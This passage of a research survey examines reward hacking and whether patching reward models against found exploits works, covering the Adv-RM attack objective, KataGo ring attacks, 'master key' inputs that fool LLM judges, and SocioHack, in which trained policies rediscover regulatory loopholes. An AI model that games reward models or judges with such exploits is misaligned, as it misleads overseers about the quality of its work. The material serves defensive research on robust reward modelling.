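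Some experimental evidence also suggests that real networks are less arbitrary than the theory allows. *Provable General Function Class Representation Learning in Multitask Bandits and MDPs* (2022) tracked how uncertain a network's outputs were on a fixed set of test images as the training set grew from 10 to 20,000. The uncertainty shrank, whereas in the worst case it would have stayed constant. The paper conjectures that this is because the inputs are ordinary images with clear content and because gradient-based training keeps the network within a small neighbourhood. The condition on the inputs is a serious limitation for reward models, since a policy can start producing text that is not ordinary during training.

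A more useful objection, from Dong and colleagues, is that a good policy may not require closing the space of exploits. Their algorithm alternates between finding the action that the current model scores highest and refitting the model to the true reward of the actions tried, much as patching does. They prove that finding the best action can take exponentially many trials, even for a one-layer network. But their algorithm reaches an approximate local maximum of the true reward, which small changes cannot improve much, in a number of trials that depends on the complexity of the reward functions considered. To reach such a point, the reward model has to be right only along the path that the optimiser takes.

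That guarantee depends on more than penalised examples, because the algorithm also trains the model to predict how the true reward slopes and curves around each action. The proof also assumes continuous actions and a noiseless reward. Even with the guarantee, a local maximum of the true reward may be a poor response.

### What robustness can cost

Three groups of theoretical results, on data, network size and computation, are relevant to whether developers have the resources to build a robust reward model. Nearly all of them use the image setting, in which an attacker makes small changes to real inputs.

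Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples needed for ordinary and robust learning. In their main model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the input is drawn from a $d$-dimensional normal distribution with mean $y\theta^\star$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The vector $\theta^\star$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, while $\sigma$ is about $d^{1/4}$ times a small constant, which makes every coordinate mostly noise.

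One labelled example is nevertheless enough for 99% accuracy. The classifier uses $w=yx$ as its weights and predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$ for a new input. The noise cancels across coordinates, and the signal adds up. But by the same arithmetic as for adversarial images, an attacker who may shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\approx\varepsilon\,d\,\sigma,$$

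when noise dominates the weights, whereas the signal is only about $d$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$, so protection requires $n$ to be around $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every algorithm's error under attack is close to 50%, however much computing power it uses.

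In one experiment, a network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures classified its training pictures almost perfectly under attack but got only 47% right on attacked test pictures. A reward model retrained on penalised examples could similarly memorise them and still fail on new exploits.

Resisting attacks doesn't always require extra data. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with features that are always $+1$ or $-1$, rounding each attacked value back to $+1$ or $-1$ removed the attack completely, and one example was again enough. A similar rounding step also helped on the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Comparable preprocessing might stop some text attacks, such as replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters before scoring. The theorem doesn't cover the data needed to resist arbitrary text, where an exploit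 need not be near any real response.

A robust function may also need a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters, they prove that any model that fits its noisy training data more closely than the noise level must satisfy

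$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level and $\epsilon$ is how far below it the model's squared error lies. About $n$ parameters suffice to fit the data at all, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$.

The proof is a counting argument. For many high-dimensional input distributions, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ gives nearly the same output on almost every input. The chance that any one such function, fixed in advance, fits $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so for any of them to be likely to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

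The result depends mainly on three assumptions. The inputs must have this concentration property, called isoperimetry. The weights must not be extremely large. The labels must contain noise that the model fits, because without noise a small smooth model might match the labels perfectly. In later work, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without isoperimetry, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for less concentrated inputs and for examples that depend on each other. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension from squared error to common classification losses, which are closer to the Bradley–Terry loss.

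Preference labels are noisy, but a reward model need not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early can avoid the conclusion of their law of robustness, and Bukharin and colleagues trained their reward models for only one pass over the data. If a reward model did fit the noise, whether the law rules out a smooth fit would depend on the effective dimension of text, which nobody knows. With 100,000 preference pairs and an effective dimension of 1,000, a smooth fit needs about $10^8$ parameters, far fewer than the 8 billion in many current reward models. If the dimension is instead the full size of the input, with 2,048 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, a smooth fit needs about $8\times10^{11}$ parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as such a model has.

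Bubeck and Sellke made a similar estimate for photographs and called it "highly speculative". Smoothness also only limits how fast the score changes between inputs, so even a perfectly smooth reward model can give a very high score to gibberish far from the data if the score rises gradually.

Even with enough data and a large enough network, finding the robust function may take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that if a robust classifier exists, a sufficiently exhaustive search can usually find it from relatively few examples. The paper then constructs a task that a simple linear classifier easily learns non-robustly, and for which a few examples contain enough information to learn robustly. It proves that no efficient algorithm can learn this task robustly if it uses only statistical averages over the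 data, as stochastic gradient descent does.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the impossibility to every polynomial-time algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task is to distinguish random bits from the output of a generator that only someone with a secret key can tell from random. Each input also has one extra bit that contains the label. An ordinary learner reads that bit and classifies every unaltered input correctly, but an attacker can flip it. A classifier that used the secret key would tolerate very large changes to the input, but no efficient learner can find it.

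The extra bit gives away the correct answer, as the answer boxes did in RewardBench's mathematics problems. But answer quality is not encrypted, and people can judge many responses well, though not perfectly, without a secret key. The hardness results show that robust learning can be infeasible for some tasks, but they don't establish whether scoring text is one of them.

### Side effects of patching

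Patching can teach the network to recognise where the penalised examples came from. If one attacking policy wrote all of them, they probably share traits of wording or format unrelated to why they scored too highly, and the network can lower its loss by penalising those traits. Suppose the exploit in the linear example also has such a trait, which the model represents as strongly as all 1,000 irrelevant features combined. The smallest weight change that lowers the exploit's score from 8.0 to 0 then puts half of the correction on the trait. The same exploit without the trait still scores 4.0, and the best exploit without it scores 5.2.

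Held-out examples from the same attacking policy wouldn't reveal this failure, because they carry the mark too. Developers could test for it by adding the mark to good responses and removing it from bad ones. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 penalised pairs made the final policy worse, and they suspect that the model overfitted to examples with too little variety.

Good responses can also lose score if they resemble an exploit. Penalising responses that repeat the prompt may lower the score of a careful answer that quotes the question before correcting a mistake in it. Penalising missing punctuation may lower the score of a poem that leaves it out on purpose. This happens because, as the gradient formula above shows, the patch lowers the score of every response whose gradient points the same way as the exploit's, regardless of quality. Developers can counter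 this by adding good responses of the affected kinds to the training data as preferred examples, but they first have to notice which kinds are affected, and the new examples also need labels.

Patching also selects for exploits that are hard to notice, because developers can penalise only what their checks catch. Bukharin and colleagues asked several judges whether their attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward had produced worse responses. Human annotators agreed in 83% of the cases they saw, but a language model with 405 billion parameters agreed in only 24%. If developers used that language model to screen for exploits, most of these attacks would stay out of the penalised set, and the patched reward model could keep rewarding them.

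Removing the obvious exploits is still worthwhile, since a policy that writes plausible answers is more useful than one that writes gibberish. But gibberish is easy for a reader to spot. After several rounds of patching, the responses that still score too highly are more likely to be fluent answers with a mistake that neither the labellers nor the automatic judges caught. A developer who sees no more gibberish may wrongly conclude that the reward model is now sound.

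## What happened when exploits were patched and the system attacked again

Researchers have tested how far networks generalise from penalised exploits to new ones in image classifiers, Go programs, reward models and language models that act as judges. They trained each system on inputs that had fooled it, with the correct labels, and then tested it again. Patched systems nearly always resist the inputs they trained on, so the result depends mostly on the choice of second test.

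### Unrecognisable images as an extra class

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) worked with images far from the training data, the kind of adversarial input that reward model exploits most resemble. They evolved the images with a program that made random changes to a population of images and kept, for each class, the one to which the network gave the highest probability. In the version they used for retraining, a small generator network computed each pixel's colour from its position, so the images consisted of stripes, symmetrical shapes and repeated motifs.

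Before any patching, a network that read MNIST digits gave the median evolved image 99.99% confidence after 200 generations. For AlexNet, which classified ImageNet photographs, the median confidence was 88.1% after 5,000 generations.

The researchers then added an extra class for fooling images, retrained the network and ran the evolution again against it. Nobody had to label the fooling images by hand, because the program had made all of them. On MNIST they started with 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are examples of each digit, and added 1,000 more in every later round. After 15 rounds the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found images that the newest network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

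On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retraining worked only when the researchers emphasised the extra class heavily, giving it 9,000 images compared with about 1,300 for an ordinary class. Similar emphasis did not help on MNIST.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how easily a network can tell evolved images from real ones. A handwritten digit is a few strokes on a plain background, and an evolved pattern of bars can share most of its features. Photographs have textures and shading that the patterns presumably lack. To check what the retrained ImageNet network had learned, the researchers showed it 70 pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people steer the same kind of generator towards images they like. People could recognise objects in these pictures, and the network had never seen any like them, but it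 still put 45 of the 70 in the extra class, so it had learned to recognise the generator's style.

Such a patch protects only against attacks in the same style as the images used for retraining. The second round of evolution used the same generator as the first. Nguyen and colleagues had also fooled the original networks with images evolved pixel by pixel and with images found by following the gradient, and both kinds look quite different from the generator's images. The drop to 11.7% gives little reason to expect the retrained network to resist them.

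### Attack positions in Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has been patched and attacked again several times. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in visits per move. At 64 visits, it already plays better than any human. Yet Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version running at 4,096 visits in 97% of games, even though the adversary lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to build a closed ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger. A human amateur can stop this attack almost every time by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring first.

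From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of the program's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained such rings. The patched network never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the adversary further against the patched network. They report that the adversary's win rate rose from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence, and that its new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one.

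The attacks and patches continued until mid-2024. The table gives the main results in order, with the amount of search that KataGo used.

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, unpatched | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, after 5 months of ring positions | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, after a year of ring positions | Ring attack, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
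| December 2023 | The same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, after training on both December attacks | December ring attack | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift attack | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | New attack with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | The same larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack, which does not use a ring, by starting from an early version of Wang's adversary that had not yet learned the ring strategy. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network had trained under that rule, and its inputs even mark the moves the rule makes illegal.

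Adding positions from both attacks to KataGo's training data nearly eliminated those attacks. It then took 293 days of computing on one graphics processor (GPU) to turn an older ring adversary into one that won 75% of games against the patched network.

The patches made KataGo somewhat harder to beat. Wang's adversary had won 72% of games against the unpatched network even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, whereas the larger-ring attack won 56% against a patched network using 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also noticed that the December ring attack always built nearly the same shape inside the ring, and they suspect that patching had left fewer variants that worked reliably.

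### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer gave a tiny share of training to attack positions, and a more intensive defence might have worked better. Tseng and colleagues therefore alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate levelled off. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new defender.

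Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on, and usually beat all the earlier attackers too. It rarely reached 100%, although the attackers were weak players that relied on one exploit. The ninth attacker, which trained for longer than the others, still won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The researchers also trained a new attacker against the final defender, again starting from the early version of Wang's adversary. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training had stopped helping. Another new attacker won 91% at 512 visits but also failed against deeper search. After nine rounds, KataGo was much harder for a new attacker to beat when KataGo searched deeply, but the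 attacker trained during those rounds still beat it.

The 5% figure somewhat understates the attack's compute relative to the defense, because most of the defender's compute went into learning Go. The original network took about 21,700 GPU-days to train, and the nine rounds added about 6,600. The new attacker took 1,400, about a fifth as much as the nine rounds.

All the attackers in this experiment used rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a human player would answer them all the same way. The defenders did not generalise smoothly between these variants. A patch can therefore miss an exploit that differs from a known one only in ways people would find uninteresting, if the network represents the two differently.

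The series also shows that a failed attack doesn't prove a defender is robust. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the defenders they had trained to beat when those defenders searched with 16 or more visits. A team that stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that its Go program was robust. But the ninth attacker beat those same defenders, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

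To test whether KataGo's type of network was the cause, they also trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a different architecture. Wang's original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version trained further against it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The remaining suspected cause is self-play training, in which a program may never face an opponent that builds rings on purpose.

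### How far the Go results carry over

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be easier to achieve there than almost anywhere else. KataGo plays ordinary games far better than people do, and it need not give up any of that strength to resist attacks. An attacker can make only legal moves. The weakness to ring attacks was also defined well enough that people can explain to a novice how to answer one. Finally, the rules determine who won, so every game against an attacker comes with a correct label.

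Reward models lack these advantages. They agree with labellers on perhaps 70% of pairs, a policy can write any string of tokens, and people must look carefully to label the subtler exploits. KataGo can also correct some of its network's mistakes by searching further, while an ordinary reward model returns a single score.

Other differences suggest that the Go results are too pessimistic for RLHF. The Go attackers trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days solely to beat one frozen opponent, and they could query the opponent's network while planning their moves. An RLHF policy receives only a score for each finished response, already writes fluently when training starts, and is usually kept close to its starting model by a KL penalty. The Go experiments are therefore better evidence that exploits survive patching than that ordinary RLHF training would find them.

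In May 2024, KataGo's developer began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. They cite one concurrent study of a network that combines the convolutional and transformer designs. This hybrid did better on a set of ring positions than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

They also suggest that a faster way to generate varied attacks might let developers train on enough of them to close the gap. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them.

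### Adversarial training of reward models

Bukharin and colleagues applied repeated patching to reward models. Their attack, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model likes and a second reward model strongly dislikes. Let $R_1$ be the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $T(x)$ be the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt $x$. The attacking policy receives

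$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is set so that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so the attacker gained most by finding text that the second model rated very low. With $\lambda=10$, a response that scores 0.5 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 20.5, while one that scores 2 with the target and 0 with the second model gets 2. In the experiments with a gold model, the attack succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts under the stricter test. This fell to 16.4% with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold.

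Bukharin and colleagues used the looser test for the attacks on three leading reward models, and asked human annotators to judge 50 samples per method. For comparison, they used a policy trained normally against a reward model, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM | Overtrained ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
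| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

In the gold-model experiments, the overtrained policy often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. A search designed to find exploits therefore found many more of them than ordinary training did, even when that training ran too long.

They tested the defence on 8-billion-parameter reward models they had trained themselves, not on those three models. After each attack, they added about 1,000 penalised pairs to the preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it. The success rate fell with each round, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

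The patched reward models were also better for ordinary training. With human preference data, policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an unpatched reward model. In the experiments with a gold model, policies' peak gold reward hardly changed, so the benefit was mainly less reward hacking later in training. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

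Adding more pairs was harmful, and a further round of patching helped little. Normal training took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of patching required training another attacking policy and another reward model, so two rounds raised the total to 672 GPU-hours. A method that uses less compute, adding randomly chosen responses to other prompts as comparison examples, was competitive with patching, although training with it was less stable.

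The attack that stopped working after two rounds had also supplied the penalised pairs. It always started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, optimised the same objective, and could find only exploits that the second reward model scored low. Its failure shows that this particular search, using about as much compute as one ordinary policy run, no longer found exploits it could use. In Go, three attackers failed in much the same way against defenders that a later attacker beat.

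A stronger test would attack the patched reward models in a different way. One option is the gibberish search that Zhang and colleagues ran against other reward models, since it starts from text that Adv-RM would be unlikely to produce. Other options are to replace the second reward model with one that has different weaknesses, or to train the attacker for much longer.

The longer stable training is partly a test of this kind, because the RLHF policy was maximising the reward model's score, not Adv-RM's objective. The patches helped against an optimiser that had not produced them. But that optimiser was already much worse at finding exploits, as the 18% to 24% success rates show.

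### Patches tested on new alterations

A patch can also be tested on alterations that differ from those in its training data but are fixed in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) used such a test in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* to evaluate REFORM, a method that patches reward models to correct scores that are too high or too low.

To find a good response that the reward model underrates, REFORM generates text one token at a time. A language model aligned with the labellers' preferences proposes several likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses the one that gives the lowest reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find a bad response that the reward model overrates, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and looks for the highest reward instead. REFORM runs both searches for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently.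 If a new response reverses the ranking, REFORM adds it to the training data with the correct order.

REFORM labels the aligned model's responses as good and the reversed model's as bad. These labels are right often enough to be useful, but some will be wrong. The benefit is that REFORM supplies preferred examples as well as rejected ones, which may limit the damage patching does to good responses that resemble an exploit.

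Pathmanathan and Huang trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on two datasets of harmful and harmless responses. They then had another language model pad the test responses, or capitalise, repeat or misspell the harmful words. The patched models lost less accuracy on average than the unpatched ones, though they did slightly worse with capitals. Patching lowered accuracy on unaltered responses from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or 3 and 9 more mistakes in 512 pairs. In the later conference version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026), they report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45% across models that include one with 14 billion parameters.

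This test shows that patches found by one method also help against alterations produced by another, which rerunning Adv-RM cannot show. But the four alterations were not adapted to the patched model, and an attacker who could search for its remaining weaknesses would probably do better. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim universal robustness. They say that generating every failure as text could be intractable, and that strong guarantees would probably need methods that work on the model's internal representations.

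*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends patching to the policy. It looks for prompts on which the policy gives a harmful answer and the reward model fails to penalise it, since neither then corrects the other. A language model composes each prompt by combining a topic, a persona (such as a security practitioner or clinician), a tactic and a goal (such as writing code or training materials). The same language model writes a harmful and a safe answer to each prompt. The researchers first retrain the reward model on these answers and then use it to retrain the policy.

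Liang and colleagues report large safety gains on several benchmarks of adversarial prompts, with little loss of ability. Repairing the reward model first makes sense, because a policy trained against the old one could learn the harmful behaviour again. But the benchmarks measure resistance to known attacks, so they are weaker evidence than a new search for attacks on the repaired reward model and policy would be.

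Researchers have also patched language models that judge whether an answer matches a reference solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that such judges often accept "master keys", which are inputs with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that only opens a line of reasoning. The researchers added examples to the training data and retrained judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The new judges accepted the same keys much less often on mathematics and general questions.

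*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) suggests that such a list of keys can be incomplete. It describes a program that starts with no list and explores short sequences to which the judge assigns a high probability of coming next. On 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the sequences it found produced false acceptances more than 90% of the time, compared with 54% to 72% for the earlier list of ten keys. These results show that resistance to the ten keys is a weak test, but they come from six open-weight judges and do not settle how well the retrained judges would resist such an attack.

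According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the keys work because the judge tends to solve the question itself instead of assessing the answer, and larger models do this more. If that is right, a patch might teach the judge to read the answer, which would defeat keys it has never seen, or it might teach the judge to reject short strings that resemble the listed keys. A judge that resists the listed keys could have learned either.

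### Patching written rules

The longest series of patches was applied to written rules instead of a network. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments in which a language model proposes strategies under some regulation. For 32 of them, the researchers took a real regulation in which lawmakers or other authorities had closed loopholes, and removed the fixes. A second language model turned each strategy into a list of actions and calculated its score from fixed descriptions of how the environment behaves.

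Reinforcement learning then rewarded high-scoring strategies, though the policy was never told to look for loopholes. After each round, a language model wrote a rule against every exploit that had succeeded, and the program added these rules to the prompt. From then on, any strategy that broke a rule earned nothing. This resembles a reward model that developers patch after every training step, except that the policy can read the patches.

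Over the standard ten rounds, the trained policy rediscovered exploits corresponding to 61% of the historical fixes. The same model, given the same growing list of rules but no updates to its weights, rediscovered 43%. In an environment about drug patents, the first rule that training produced closed a loophole that the United States Congress had closed in 2003, which let companies delay generic competitors several times. Later rules dealt with payments to generic manufacturers, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013, and then with practices that Congress has debated but not yet restricted.

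Liu and colleagues ran five environments for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept appearing until the end. In the drug-patent environment and in one about credit cards, later strategies kept the same exploit and adapted their wording to the accumulated rules. The researchers attribute this to the patches, many of which banned the visible form of an exploit but not its underlying mechanism.

Most of the five runs reached their highest scores early, and many of the later strategies scored low. The patches may therefore have closed the highest-scoring exploits and left a long series of weaker ones, though the policy may also have been running out of new strategies to try. The number of remaining exploits doesn't determine the harm they do, because a reward model with many exploits is still safe to train against if they score below honest answers.

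Larger penalties did not stop the policy from finding exploits either. The researchers multiplied all the penalties in the scoring rules by factors of up to 20, which delayed the discovery of the first loophole but had little effect on how many historical loopholes the policy eventually found.

These results may not apply directly to reward models, because a written rule covers only what its wording covers, whereas retraining a network on one exploit can lower the scores of many related ones. The simulator and the scoring also depend on a language model. Its judgement of whether a strategy matched a historical fix agreed with human annotators in 93 of 100 sampled comparisons, but the simulated economies are much simpler than real ones. SocioHack is best taken as an example of how long the cycle of exploits and patches can continue when patches generalise very little.

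### What separates the successes from the failures

Patches seem to work best when exploits share a feature that legitimate inputs lack. The retrained ImageNet network could reject evolved patterns by their style, which photographs do not have. A judge can learn that no correct answer consists of a single colon. The MNIST and Go exploits had no such feature. An evolved pattern may contain the same bars as a real digit, and a ring of stones is sometimes safe and sometimes not, so the network has to use finer details to tell these cases apart.

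If this also holds for reward models, patching should work better against gibberish and empty answers than against fluent mistakes. No experiment here tested that directly. Most of Adv-RM's exploits, such as missing punctuation or a repeated prompt, were the kind that should be easier to patch, which may be one reason two rounds were enough to stop the attack.

The strength of the second test matters at least as much. Developers learn little from replaying an old attack, since training KataGo on even a small share of ring positions was enough to defeat the original adversary. Further training of the attacker defeated every patched version of KataGo, and a new run of evolution fooled every retrained MNIST network. Adv-RM is an exception, because its attacker trained against the patched reward model and still failed. Reward models may be easier to patch than Go programs, or the attacker may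 have needed a longer run or another starting point. The published experiments don't show which explanation is right.

Whether a patch succeeds also depends on what the developer needs from it. Several of these experiments show that patching makes the remaining exploits harder to find, though none gives reason to believe that it removes them all. New attackers had almost no success against the ninth Go defender at 4,096 visits, and policies could train two to three times longer against patched reward models before their quality fell below where it started. That may be enough for a developer who plans a single training run of known length. But to rely on it, the developer would need to estimate the least optimisation that could find a remaining exploit, and every attack so far gives only an upper limit on that amount.

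## Changing the reward model itself

Patching can correct only the exploits that somebody has found. Developers can also change how a reward model scores responses by combining several models, removing the influence of cues such as length, or adding a second network that looks for exploits.

Researchers have tested these defences with widely varying rigour. The easiest test to pass scores a fixed set of responses. Training a policy against the defended model is a harder test, because the policy adapts to the model. The hardest test is a new search for exploits of the defended model, which finds far more of them than ordinary training does.

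### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several separately trained reward models. If the models make different mistakes, their disagreement can expose an exploit. Write $r_1,\dots,r_k$ for the scores, $\bar r$ for their mean and $s$ for their standard deviation. Three common ways to combine them are

$$\bar r,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \bar r-\lambda s,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. The table applies these rules to invented scores from three models, with $\lambda=1$.

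| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unusual, better answer | 6.0, 3.0, 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Exploit of one model | 9.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Exploit of all three | 5.4, 5.0, 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The mean ranks the exploit that only one model overrates above the ordinary answer, while the two cautious rules rank it far below. The drawback of the cautious rules is that they also rank the unusual answer below the ordinary one. None of the rules marks down the exploit that all three models overrate.

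Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested such rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and their penalty was a multiple of the variance $s^2$. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among labellers. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, they saw no overoptimisation under either cautious rule. Using the mean did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

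Overoptimisation was harder to prevent under reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. Training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary offset in each model's scores. If one model scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the other models do, it always supplies the minimum and the others have no effect. To prevent this, the researchers added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

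They then tested whether reward models built on the same pretrained language model share errors. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when one of them picked the best of n responses, reward models built on other copies scored its picks much lower than those built on the same copy did. A likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from features learned in pretraining, and the preference data don't determine how those features should affect the score of unfamiliar text. Models with the same features then tend to extrapolate in the same way.

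On summaries of Reddit posts, responses chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time. Using five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. These comparisons were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors. Evaluations of the policies trained by reinforcement learning showed more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data.

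Even ensemble members with different pretraining shared exploits. About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids mistakes by claiming less. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so penalizing disagreement among them would have done little. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where a policy can end up.

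For the linear reward model with 1,000 irrelevant features, an ensemble helps only if its members are trained on different data. Five such models fitted to the same preference pairs would have identical weights, because their loss has a single minimum, so combining them would change nothing. If each had its own 23,000 pairs, averaging their scores would cut the contribution of the best exploit's irrelevant features from 8.0 to $8.0/\sqrt5$, or about 3.6. That is still above the honest best of 2, and a single model trained on all 115,000 pairs would improve just as much. Deep networks reach different solutions from different seeds, so ensembling them helps somewhat, but they all still learn the misleading patterns in their shared data.

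### Cheaper ways to use several models

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute to run as one model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, including several scoring heads on one shared network, and LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights for each member. The paper cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate heads did.

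WARM, proposed by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues in 2024, averages the parameters of several reward models into one network:

$$\bar\theta=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\theta_i.$$

Scoring with the averaged model takes no more compute than scoring with a single model. If the models differed only in their final linear layer, averaging their weights would give exactly the mean of their scores. For whole networks, the result only approximates that mean, and only if the parameters are close together, which usually requires the same pretraining. WARM therefore cannot easily use the more varied ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues, who note that work on weight averaging had covered only models with shared pretraining. WARM also produces a single score, so disagreement between the models cannot be calculated.

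Other work tries to keep the uncertainty penalty without the ensemble. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to any trained reward model. Singha's *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or simulated annotators give different ratings. In small grid worlds, policies trained on the discounted reward hacked it up to 93.6% less often. The method assumes that the reward's error is at most some increasing function of the disagreement. The list-writing policy shows that this assumption can fail for language reward models, because all the models agreed and were wrong.

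### Removing irrelevant cues

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long answers can try to remove length from the score. ODIN, a 2024 method by Lichang Chen and colleagues, gives the reward model two scoring heads, one for length and one for quality. Training pushes the influence of length into the first head and out of the second. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

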